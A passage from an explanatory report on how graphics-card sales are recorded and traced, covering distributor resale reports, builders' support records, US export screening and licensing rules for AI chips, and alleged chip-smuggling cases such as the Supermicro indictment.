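
On line 3, the distributor has entered Lakeside PCs, a reseller, as the end user because it knows of no other customer. Resellers often have no duty to name their customers. In Law Insider's *Resale Agreement*, a contract between Ingram Micro and a reseller, an ordinary order contains the product, quantity, part number, price and shipping address. Only a government order also includes the end user's name and postcode. The shipping address may still show where the goods went if the reseller asked the distributor to deliver directly to its customer. But under its 2026 terms, Ingram Micro owes its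 resellers no duty to check their delivery instructions or the recipient's identity, although export rules may separately require it to screen customers.

The account number on line 4 belongs to a system integrator, which will build the 12 cards into workstations and sell those under its own part numbers. Line 5 records a return of 35 gaming cards. Without serial numbers, the board partner can't tell whether the cards came from the July delivery or an earlier one.

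On line 6, the distributor sells 150 cards to another distributor, which trades mainly with smaller dealers. If that company has no contract with the board partner, the cards can't be traced past Miami. If it does send reports, the same cards will appear in both files, and anyone who adds up the two must remove the duplicates.

The report correctly names the end user of 30 of its net 581 cards, or about 5%. The share is 71% for workstation cards (30 of 42) and zero for gaming cards. A check for blank fields would find only one fault, the missing location on line 4, even though the report doesn't correctly name the end user of most cards.

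The report is also out of date when it arrives. If the distributor sends the file on 4 August, the sale on line 1 is already a month old. The distributor has no reason to correct the entry if the engineering firm resells its cards in September.

### How reliable are the reports?

Manufacturers complain about the quality of this data, but the published figures are weak evidence. In Model N's *2014 Channel Data Management Survey Results* (2016), 32% of respondents rated cleaning the data they received as their hardest task. One of the main reasons for cleaning it was to identify end customers. Another leading problem was getting partners to submit reports at all. Model N's *Best Practices for Managing Channel Data* (2020) claims that 80% of the data from reporting partners is "bad". Model N sells software that manages such data. "Bad" could also mean anything from a misspelt street to a missing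 customer, so the figure does not measure the share of sales with a wrong buyer.

The kinds of error in these reports are better documented than their frequency. Interlynx's *POS (Point of Sale) Management* describes a tool that looks for missing files, customers the manufacturer can't match to a location, and part numbers that aren't in its catalogue. Forrester's *Tech Spotlight*, which describes how General Electric cleaned up its distributors' data, identifies duplicates as another problem. Compare the Cloud's *Shining a Light on IT Sales Data* points out that manufacturers have traditionally had to rely on whatever data their partners submit, accurate or not.

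These figures don't show how often the named end user is the real one. A manufacturer could find out by taking a random sample of entries, asking for the matching reseller invoices and contacting the customers. The sample would need to include ordinary stock sales, because special-price claims alone would cover only the sales with the most paperwork.

### Why distributors protect customers' names

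A reseller's customer list is one of its main assets. A manufacturer that knows which firm buys 30 workstations every three years can approach that firm directly. Dealers voiced this fear when HP introduced Amplify, a partner programme that asked them to share customer data. The Cannata Report (2021), a trade publication for office-equipment dealers, wrote that many dealers found the idea of sharing customers' names abhorrent, and that some suspected HP of planning to sell direct. Others worried that compatible supplies from other makers would become harder to sell.

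About five years later, The Cannata Report's *HP Amplify Evolves* concluded that the feared loss of customers had not happened and put participation in the 90% range. The article draws on an interview with an HP executive, so it isn't an independent check. Still, the participation rate suggests dealers will share customer data when enough of their income depends on it.

Data can also leak to competitors through the manufacturer. In *Majority partner sees the data*, a suggestion posted on a Microsoft site, Stein passed on concerns from the distribution side that Microsoft's data feeds revealed too much to potential rivals. Because a customer may buy licences from several partners, the suggestion was to show the customer's data only to the partner with the majority. Distributors also have a financial motive to guard detailed sales data, since they can charge for it, as Ingram Micro's contracts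 provide.

Contracts restrict what each side may do with the information. Nvidia promises in its partner terms to use members' information only for internal purposes. Ingram Micro's agreement with Websense protected information that was confidential by nature, even if it was unmarked, which would probably include customer lists. Ingram Micro's data terms for suppliers expressly define customer lists as Ingram Micro's data.

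Such clauses would make it hard for a manufacturer to give resale reports to a researcher or a voluntary chip registry, but they are a much weaker barrier to a government with legal powers. Ingram Micro's export terms make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. The Websense agreement required a company under investigation to pay the other company's direct costs of producing documents for investigators.

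### Gaming cards, workstation cards and servers

For gaming cards, resale reports mainly help manufacturers count stock and identify dealers. Distributors sell most of these cards to retailers and small resellers, at prices that don't depend on the final customer. Bonus schemes such as PNY's can add the name of the reseller or its salesperson, but a manufacturer has no reason to pay for the name of every gamer. A large order from a single dealer may stand out, but the manufacturer would then have to ask the dealer where the cards went.

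Workstation cards are easier to trace when an organisation buys enough of them to negotiate a special price, because the manufacturer then has the customer's name, an agreement number and a right to see supporting documents. It gets none of these when a design studio buys two cards at the normal price, and the report may list the reseller as the end user. A buyer could avoid being identified by giving up the discount and placing several small orders.

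Server sales probably give manufacturers the most customer names, because sellers discuss the configuration and price with the customer before the sale. During shortages, buyers have more reason to explain who they are and what they are building because, according to Pinsent Masons, distributors commonly favour projects already under way and customers willing to commit for several years. But the server manufacturer usually receives the resale report, which lists servers rather than GPUs. Nvidia may not learn the customer's name unless the seller has also registered the deal with Nvidia.

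## Customer records of builders, server makers and resellers

A distributor's resale report lists an engineering firm's workstations once, in the month of the sale. The builder deals with the firm for years afterwards because it has agreed to repair the machines. Its customer file starts with the order, and it adds to the file whenever the firm reports a fault or a move, or renews a support contract.

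### What the file contains

Each machine has an identifier that links its entries in the customer records. Dell uses a service tag, a seven-character code on the case that is also stored in the machine's built-in software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) uses a serial number with a product number, and Lenovo uses a serial number with a machine type. Anyone who types a service tag into Dell's support site can normally see the model, the warranty dates and the original parts, including any GPUs, but only Dell can see the customer's name.

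The table follows an invented file for a biotechnology company's eight-GPU server.

| Date | Event | What the manufacturer learns |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The factory builds the server | Machine number, configuration, serial numbers of all eight GPUs |
| April 2026 | An engineer installs it | Company, contact person, street address, room |
| January 2027 | An engineer replaces a faulty GPU | The address is still right; one GPU serial number has changed |
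| June 2028 | The company moves to another building | Nothing, unless the company reports the move |
| April 2029 | The support contract ends | The company has not renewed |
| May 2029 | A dealer buys the server | Nothing, unless somebody transfers the ownership |

The file is more reliable in January 2027 than it was on the day of the sale. By the end of 2028 it lists the wrong address, and by mid-2029 it also lists the wrong owner.

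The contact person is often the first entry to go out of date, because employees change jobs more often than companies move. It also has the most legal protection, since European data protection law covers an employee's name and e-mail address but generally not information about the company itself. A manufacturer could therefore delete the contact and keep the entries for the organisation, the machine and the site.

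Dell has an online form that moves a service tag from one customer to another when a machine changes owner. A buyer has good reason to fill it in while the machine still has two years of repair cover, but much less reason once the cover has ended. Dell's transfer records are therefore likely to be most complete for fairly new machines.

### Large manufacturers, server specialists and small builders

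Which company holds these records can depend on who built the machine. A large manufacturer such as Dell, HPE or Lenovo usually installs the GPUs in its own factory and sends engineers or contractors to repair machines on site. It therefore has both the serial numbers and a recent address, even if a reseller handled the sale.

Supermicro, a Californian server specialist, sells both complete and partly built systems. When a reseller adds the graphics cards, Supermicro's build record covers the chassis and motherboard, and only the reseller has a list of the GPUs. Customers also often send faulty parts back instead of paying for on-site service, so Supermicro gets a return address but doesn't see the machine.

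A small workstation builder, such as Puget Systems in the US, typically sells directly to the user and installs every card itself, so its records can be the most complete for a given machine. But there are many such firms, each with its own software, and a firm's records may disappear when it closes.

| | Large manufacturer | Server specialist | Small workstation builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the GPUs | Usually the factory | The factory or a reseller | The builder |
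| Who is surest to have the end user's name | Manufacturer or reseller | Often the reseller | The builder |
| Usual repair | Engineer's visit | Returned part, or a visit at extra cost | Returned part or machine |
| Main weakness | Sales through resellers and leasing companies | GPUs added after Supermicro's build | Files scattered over many small firms |

### How much do repairs help?

Support contracts record GPU locations more reliably than invoices because repair engineers need the site address, while nobody has a reason to correct an invoice after payment. This advantage is limited because engineers visit only the machines that break.

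Suppose a builder sells 1,000 workstations, and each year 10% of them move or change hands without the builder being told. If the builder never checks, its records are right for about 729 machines after three years (1,000 × 0.9³). If engineers also visit 15% of the machines at the end of each year and correct any wrong entries, the records are right for about 800, only 71 more. A support renewal at that point that asks the customer to confirm every machine's address could correct nearly all the rest. If customers let their support lapse instead and the visits stop, the number falls to about 648 by the end of the fifth year.

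Remote monitoring can provide some information between visits. Dell, HPE and Lenovo all offer software that automatically reports faults to the manufacturer, along with the machine's serial number and current parts. These reports are good evidence that a machine is running and of which GPUs it contains, but weaker evidence of its location, because the street address is usually whatever the customer entered during setup. Customers can also leave the software off, and laboratories with secure networks often do.

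### Machines that the files miss

Leasing separates the owner from the user. If a hospital leases 20 workstations, the builder's records may list a finance company as the buyer and the hospital only as the delivery address. When the lease ends, the finance company sells the machines to a refurbisher, but those records may still list the hospital.

Builders' sales records miss cards that owners add later. A design studio might buy ten workstations with basic graphics, then fit powerful cards from a shop a year later. The builder's records would have the right customer and building but a GPU count of almost zero. If a dealer strips the cards out of an old server and sells them separately, the server maker's records still place them with the original buyer.

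Resellers can also register machines under their own name to keep a client's name private, for the same commercial reasons that distributors guard their customer lists. A buyer may also be a front for someone else. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), prosecutors accused Hsu of buying the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets. If the supplier had recorded the buyer as "Hao Global, Texas", the record would have been correct but would not have shown who was going to use the chips.

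The payments gave a better clue, because more than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and his company originated in China, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. A related criminal complaint alleges that intermediaries obtained GPUs by falsely naming customers in the US or in countries that needed no export licence.

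### The Supermicro indictment

The hardest test of these records so far involves large servers rather than workstations. In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

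The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The department also alleges that Supermicro often assembled the servers in the US and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1, and that a logistics firm then repacked them for shipment to China without the necessary US licence.

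Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department didn't specify in its statement how much of this hardware reached China in total, but it said that at least $510 million of servers did between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives worked together to prepare false documents and get the orders approved inside Supermicro. Supermicro's file on Company-1 would still have looked complete, with a named organisation, purchase orders, deliveries and documents presenting Company-1 as the end user. Such end-user statements are a standard part of export screening. If the allegation is true, the documents agreed with each other because the same people were behind them, so comparing them could not have exposed the scheme.

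Prosecutors say the defendants prepared fake servers for site checks, which should have been a stronger test. In August 2025, Supermicro audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. By then, the real machines had allegedly gone to China and the defendants had filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Some of the replicas, carrying serial-number labels, were allegedly used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this staging to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the department's officer.

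A manufacturer can use its build records to check whether the GPUs themselves are present, which counting boxes and reading labels can't establish. Its inspectors could switch on a random sample of servers and compare the GPUs' electronic serial numbers with the factory's list. Replicas that don't work would fail immediately. A successful test would show only that the sampled servers were there that day, since a customer could ship them elsewhere the following week.

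An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that the allegations pointed to serious compliance failures, but also called the scheme "pretty sophisticated". Both judgments seem fair. The people accused of evading the company's checks included one of its senior executives, and ordinary customer records offer little protection against someone in that position.

### Replies and the state of the case

In a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board, while Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea makes the central story more credible, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

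The court postponed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence in a criminal investigation (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The company's response could include documents that matter to the defence.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. A few days later, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) described the company as an apparent victim of schemes that had deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities.

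In August 2026, Supermicro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had ended. The investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged smuggling scheme, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The company also dismissed employees in sales, business development and technical support, The Circuit reported. The dismissal of support staff raises the possibility that some of them had seen signs of where the servers really were, but doesn't establish it.

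Singapore has opened its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive to the Singapore authorities and had cooperated fully with those in the US and Taiwan.

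### Should the missing data-centre space have been a warning?

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers would need. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of operating AI data centres, so a new site of that size would have been easy to notice.

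The officials' figure is plausible. If an eight-GPU server costs $400,000 and draws 12 kilowatts, both rough assumptions, then $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers that draw 75 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment might add 30%, for a total of about 98 megawatts. Anyone with the sales total and a price list could make this estimate without visiting Thailand.

Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson called "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation" an opportunity for America, not a red flag. Nvidia argues that a young company can order servers first, then use them as security for loans to pay for data-centre space. The company says it has followed the rules, and nobody has accused it of helping smugglers.

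This answer is reasonable on the day of the first order, but it becomes weaker as deliveries continue, because servers lose value in storage and a borrower has to pay interest. By August 2025, Company-1 had supposedly stored a large stock, and a seller could have asked for a signed lease, a power contract and a date for switching the machines on. Supermicro was better placed than Nvidia to ask, since it took the orders and carried out the audit. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia had the same figures at the time.

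A case in Taiwan suggests that asking buyers about data-centre space is useful but not enough. Prosecutors have charged eight people in connection with 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the news report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* from 聯合新聞網. Nvidia and Supermicro sent staff to inspect the planned data centre in September 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyer had passed off a price quote from the data-centre operator as a lease, and that the rented area could not support 130 servers. They also allege that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew this and hid it from the company's inspectors.

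One defendant, a project manager at the data-centre operator, denies the charges. He compared his company's role to a landlord's and said customers in the industry commonly move their servers. Prosecutors say the problem came to light when the last 56 servers were about to leave for Japan. Customs officers demanded an export permit, and the application for it contained false information.

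## Export screening and the records it creates

Besides requiring permits like the one in the Taiwanese case, export law makes sellers check foreign orders before the goods leave. These checks can produce a fuller record of the buyer than an ordinary sale does. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the rules for AI chips. These rules cover exports and many resales inside other countries, but mostly not sales between American companies.

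### One order for Penang

Suppose Harbor Structural Engineers, the invented Toledo firm that bought 30 workstation cards at a special price, opens an office in Penang, Malaysia. In December 2026, its subsidiary there orders 20 of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards from a local reseller. The reseller has none in stock, so it passes the order to a distributor in the US.

The distributor first looks up the card's export control classification number (ECCN), a code that helps determine which destinations need a licence. Manufacturers normally supply the code. The RTX PRO 6000 is fast enough to fall under the controls on advanced chips.

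The distributor then compares the names of the reseller, the subsidiary and the freight forwarder with government lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List contains foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain US goods. The Treasury Department's main sanctions list contains people and companies that Americans generally may not deal with. Screening software also looks for near matches, since one Chinese or Arabic name can have several English spellings. An employee reviews each match and records why the distributor cleared or rejected it. A shell company registered last month will probably pass, because no official has had a reason to list it.

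In October 2023, BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China or Macau, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The distributor therefore needs to know who owns the Penang company as well as its address, and may ask for an extract from the company register. Invoices and resale reports seldom name a buyer's owner, but that information would help anyone trying to work out whether five small buyers are really one large one.

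Next, the subsidiary signs an end-user statement, in which it gives the office address, describes what the cards are for, and promises not to pass them on in breach of US rules. Many sellers ask for a statement even when the law doesn't require it. A signed statement can still be false, as the allegations in the Supermicro case illustrate, but a false one can help prosecutors later.

The distributor also looks for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Long-standing examples include a customer who won't explain what the product is for, a product that doesn't suit the customer's business, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. An office that simulates bridges could reasonably order 20 fast cards, but not 2,000. BIS added eight more red flags in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One, from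 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. A red flag doesn't forbid the sale, but the distributor has to resolve it before shipping and would be wise to record how.

Finally, the distributor decides whether it needs a licence. Since November 2026, advanced chips for Malaysia have needed one unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US. Harbor does, so the distributor can ship the cards and report the sale to BIS. To sell to a Malaysian-owned firm, the distributor would have to apply for a licence and wait for approval. Applications for these chips must include purchase orders, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, so BIS sees a commercial document as well as the applicant's description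 of the deal.

The distributor must keep its export records for at least five years after the export, any later re-export or diversion it knows about, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. Since March 2025, the period has been ten years for transactions under US sanctions rules. Five years covers much of a graphics card's working life, but the distributor doesn't have to update the file during that time, so if Harbor sells the cards in 2028, the file will still show Penang in 2031.

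### Sales inside the United States

The table compares the Penang order with the same order for Harbor's office in Toledo.

| Step | Record it creates | Does US law require it for the Toledo order? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the product | ECCN beside the product code | No, though the code may already be in the catalogue |
| Check the sanctions list | Names, date, result | Sellers must not deal with listed parties, so most check |
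| Check export lists and owners | Names, parent company, result | No, unless the seller has reason to expect an export |
| Get an end-user statement | Signed address and purpose | No |
| Look for warning signs | Notes on how the seller resolved them | Only as signs of a planned illegal export |
| Get a licence or file a report | Application or monthly report | No |
| Keep the export file | All of the above | No |

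The main gap in export screening is domestic sales. An American dealer breaks the law if it sells cards knowing that the buyer will smuggle them abroad, but it has no general duty to find out where they are going. A buyer who takes the cards out of the country becomes the exporter and has to run the checks on itself. For Alan Hao Hsu's alleged supplier in North Carolina, the smuggled chips were a domestic sale to a company in Texas.

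If one Malaysian company sells a controlled card to another, US law treats the sale as a "transfer (in-country)", which may need a licence from BIS. The same sale between two companies in Ohio does not need one because, according to the National Law Review, the term covers only changes inside foreign countries.

### Which graphics cards need a licence?

The answer depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, the measure of a chip's speed in the US rules. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the GeForce RTX 5090, using 4-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised speed. The rules use the speed without it, so the calculation is:

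3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the present approach. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest category, even if its maker doesn't sell it for data centres. Below 4,800, the rules exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more can need a licence if their performance is high enough for their area.

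The next table applies the 4,800 limit to some well-known cards, using the speeds that Nvidia and AMD advertise. The results are calculations, not official classifications.

| Card | Market | Advertised speed, with sparsity | Bits | Approximate TPP | At or above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | Consumer | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 | Yes |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | Consumer | 1,321 | 8 | 5,284 | Yes |
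| GeForce RTX 4090 D | Consumer, China | 1,177 | 8 | 4,708 | No |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | Consumer | 1,801 | 4 | 3,602 | No |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | Consumer | 1,557 | 4 | 3,114 | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Workstation | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 | Yes |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 1,457 | 8 | 5,828 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell | Workstation | 2,064 | 4 | 4,128 | No |

The RTX 4090 is the most surprising entry in the table, but Nvidia confirmed to investors in October 2023 that the new rule affected it. Nvidia then released the slightly slower RTX 4090 D for China, which the table shows is just under the limit.

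Only the fastest consumer and workstation cards fall under the strictest category, and most buyers choose something slower. The limit, a TPP of 4,800, also applies to each chip separately. A workstation with four RTX 5080s has a combined TPP of about 14,400, nearly that of an H100, but each chip is below the limit. A distributor can export hundreds of these machines to Malaysia without creating any of the special records for advanced chips, though it would still have to screen the buyers' names.

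### The November 2026 rule

The new requirements come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, and it may still change.

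The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't lawfully buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The National Law Review converted the limit into numbers of data-centre GPUs. The last two rows below apply the same arithmetic to the cards in the previous table.

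| GPU | TPP each | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 8,000 | 1,501 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |

A single office installation falls far below the limit, since one server with eight H100s reaches about 1% of it. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, because an earlier rule would have let exporters send more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

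BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, including sites that share work over a network without a dedicated physical connection, so an operator can't stay under the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The total counts only advanced chips and the equipment that contains them. As WilmerHale describes the measure, RTX 5080s would apparently not count towards it in any number.

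### Records about a customer's customers

A chip supplier once needed only the data centre's name and owner, but now it also has to find out whom the data centre serves. BIS expects the supplier to learn enough about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

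Export screening puts information about users into the files of companies that previously had little reason to hold it. A server maker might have a list of a Malaysian data centre's largest customers, their parent companies and the computing power each rents. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre businesses to track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that ban resale and restricted uses and give the other side a right to audit.

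The supplier keeps most of this information and has to produce it when BIS asks, so BIS can't search it as it could a central register. The quality of the information also depends on the data centre, which has a commercial reason to keep its customers' names private and may rent capacity to a broker that rents it out again. The rule is meant to cover such arrangements. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it can apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a Chinese company.

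The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this rule in writing, and the notice is then evidence that the recipient knew it. Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS didn't define "significant".

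An exception covers computing power that customers use only to recommend products or content, for example in an online shop. It also creates a record, because the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier made.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules, and Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly extend those rules to remote access. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule. The monthly reports described below look more likely to survive a challenge because they accompany physical shipments of chips, which BIS has long regulated.

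### Monthly reports under section 743.10

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments to China and a few dozen other destinations already needed licences. The new requirement depends on the product and the country, so it can apply to a single card in an office as well as to a data centre. Most exceptions to the licence requirement aren't available for the five countries, and a distributor of gaming cards would have to check whether one of the few that remain covers its sale.

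When the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US, the supplier does not need a licence if it files monthly reports under section 743.10 of the export regulations. The National Law Review (2026) lists the required fields, and the table shows them completed for Harbor's order.

| Field | Entry for the invented order | Use and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction parties | US distributor, Malaysian reseller, Harbor's subsidiary in Penang | Shows the dealer and the user together |
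| Their ultimate parents | Includes Harbor in Toledo | Can link subsidiaries with different names |
| Ultimate destination | Penang, Malaysia | Correct on delivery |
| Additional end users | None | Depends on what the buyer discloses |
| ECCN, down to its paragraph | For example, 4A090.a | Shows which control applies |
| Product name and stock code | RTX PRO 6000 and the maker's code | Identifies the model, not the individual card |
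| TPP | About 8,000 per card | Lets BIS add up different products |
| Quantity | 20 | Allows totals by owner and country |
| Transaction date | 10 December 2026 | Puts sales in order |

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, which for this sale is 4 January 2027. A distributor that ships on the last day of a month may therefore have only one working day to report. Unlike many resale reports, every complete section 743.10 report includes the names of the user and its parent company.

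With these fields, BIS could also easily add up everything that companies with the same parent received, even if each subsidiary used a different dealer. It could then compare the total with the parent's business and look for the kind of mismatch that US officials say Nvidia should have noticed at OBON.

The list doesn't include serial numbers, so if police find an RTX PRO 6000 in Shenzhen, they can't tell from the report alone whether it was one of Harbor's 20. US rules already require exporters of certain thermal cameras to report the serial number of every camera that has one, along with the recipient's name, address and telephone number, according to another page of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A distributor that scans serial numbers when it packs an order could add them to the chip report with little extra work.

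An older rule requires exporters to file reports after shipping high-performance computers to certain countries, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 743.10 applies the same basic method to AI chips, but for recipients headquartered in the United States.

The monthly reports can track a card beyond its first sale, because companies that re-export or transfer chips have to file them too. Suppose Harbor's Penang subsidiary sells five cards. If the buyer is the Malaysian branch of another US company, the subsidiary should file its own report. If the buyer is a Malaysian-owned firm, the subsidiary needs a licence. Either way, BIS should learn the new holder's name. But a small engineering office may not know that US export law applies when it sells five used graphics cards.

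Moving the cards to another office in Malaysia probably creates no report, since neither the user nor the use has changed. So the recorded destination can go out of date even if everybody follows the rule.

An invented month of sales shows how much hardware the reports leave out. A distributor ships 500 gaming cards to Malaysia, of which 420 are RTX 5080s and 80 are RTX 5090s. Companies with US parents receive 50 of the RTX 5090s, and the other 30 go to Malaysian companies under licence. The monthly report covers 50 cards, or 10% of the shipment. With the licence records, BIS has details of 80 cards, or 16%. These are the faster cards, so they account for about 26% of the computing power:

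(80 × 6,704) ÷ (80 × 6,704 + 420 × 3,602) ≈ 0.26

If the distributor had sent all 500 cards to Germany, the rule would have produced no monthly report, and normally no licence application either.

### How well does screening work?

The monthly reports are too new to judge. The first ones, for sales after 19 November, were due on 1 December 2026. More evidence exists about the older checks, but it comes mainly from investigations of failures. Sellers rarely publish how many orders they refuse, which is needed to calculate how often screening succeeds.

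In September 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that chips from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments had continued to turn up in Russian weapons despite export controls. The staff criticised the companies' oversight of their distributors, including weak auditing of the distributors' export checks. Many of the chips were cheap parts that distributors sell in enormous numbers, which makes them harder to trace than a graphics card worth thousands of dollars. The criticism is still relevant to GPUs because GPU makers also rely on distributors to screen buyers they don't deal with directly.

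In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even the lowest figure implies that many orders got past screening or were never screened. The estimate can't separate failed screening abroad from domestic purchases that nobody had to screen. Grunewald and Fist also argued that BIS had far too few people, with one officer abroad covering all of Southeast Asia. More reports will help only if BIS has the staff to read them and visit the addresses.

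Nvidia has said that the would-be smugglers in one 2026 case failed its checks. This is the company's own account of its performance, but some refusals are to be expected because a crude false identity is easy to spot. A refused buyer can then try a smaller dealer. Invoices record only completed sales, so the second dealer would not learn of the refusal from ordinary sales records.

The EarthMade indictment of October 2026 is closer to the trade in ordinary graphics cards. Prosecutors accuse a solution provider (a dealer that sells hardware as part of complete systems) of naming false end users. The indictment covers RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards, the two consumer models above the 4,800 limit in the earlier table. If the allegation is true, a supplier could have screened every name it received and found nothing wrong, because the dealer could choose names that would pass screening.

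A supplier can test for this by contacting the supposed end user through an address or phone number that the dealer didn't provide. In the Penang example, the distributor could call Harbor's head office in Toledo and ask whether the company had ordered 20 cards. BIS could do the same with the parent companies in its monthly reports. This would catch a dealer who had used Harbor's name without permission, but not a Harbor employee who was helping the dealer.

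## Purchase records of shops and online marketplaces

A shop that sells one gaming GPU to a consumer seldom has an end-user statement or support contract for the sale. Its information about the buyer depends mainly on how the buyer orders and pays.

### What the shop and the bank each know

The table shows the usual position for one new graphics card. Details vary between shops.

| Type of sale | What the seller usually holds | What the buyer's bank usually holds |
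|---|---|---|
| Cash at the counter | Product, price, branch, time | No record of the purchase |
| Bank card at the counter | The same, plus the last digits of the bank card or a code that stands for it | Account holder's name and address, shop, time, amount |
| Loyalty account | Purchase history under a name, e-mail address or phone number | The same, if the customer pays by bank card |
| Online order | Name, e-mail, phone, billing and delivery addresses, IP address | The same |
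| Click-and-collect | Buyer's details, branch, sometimes the name of the person collecting | The same |
| Marketplace sale | Marketplace: account, order, payment. Outside seller: order and often delivery details | Often the marketplace's name instead of the seller's |

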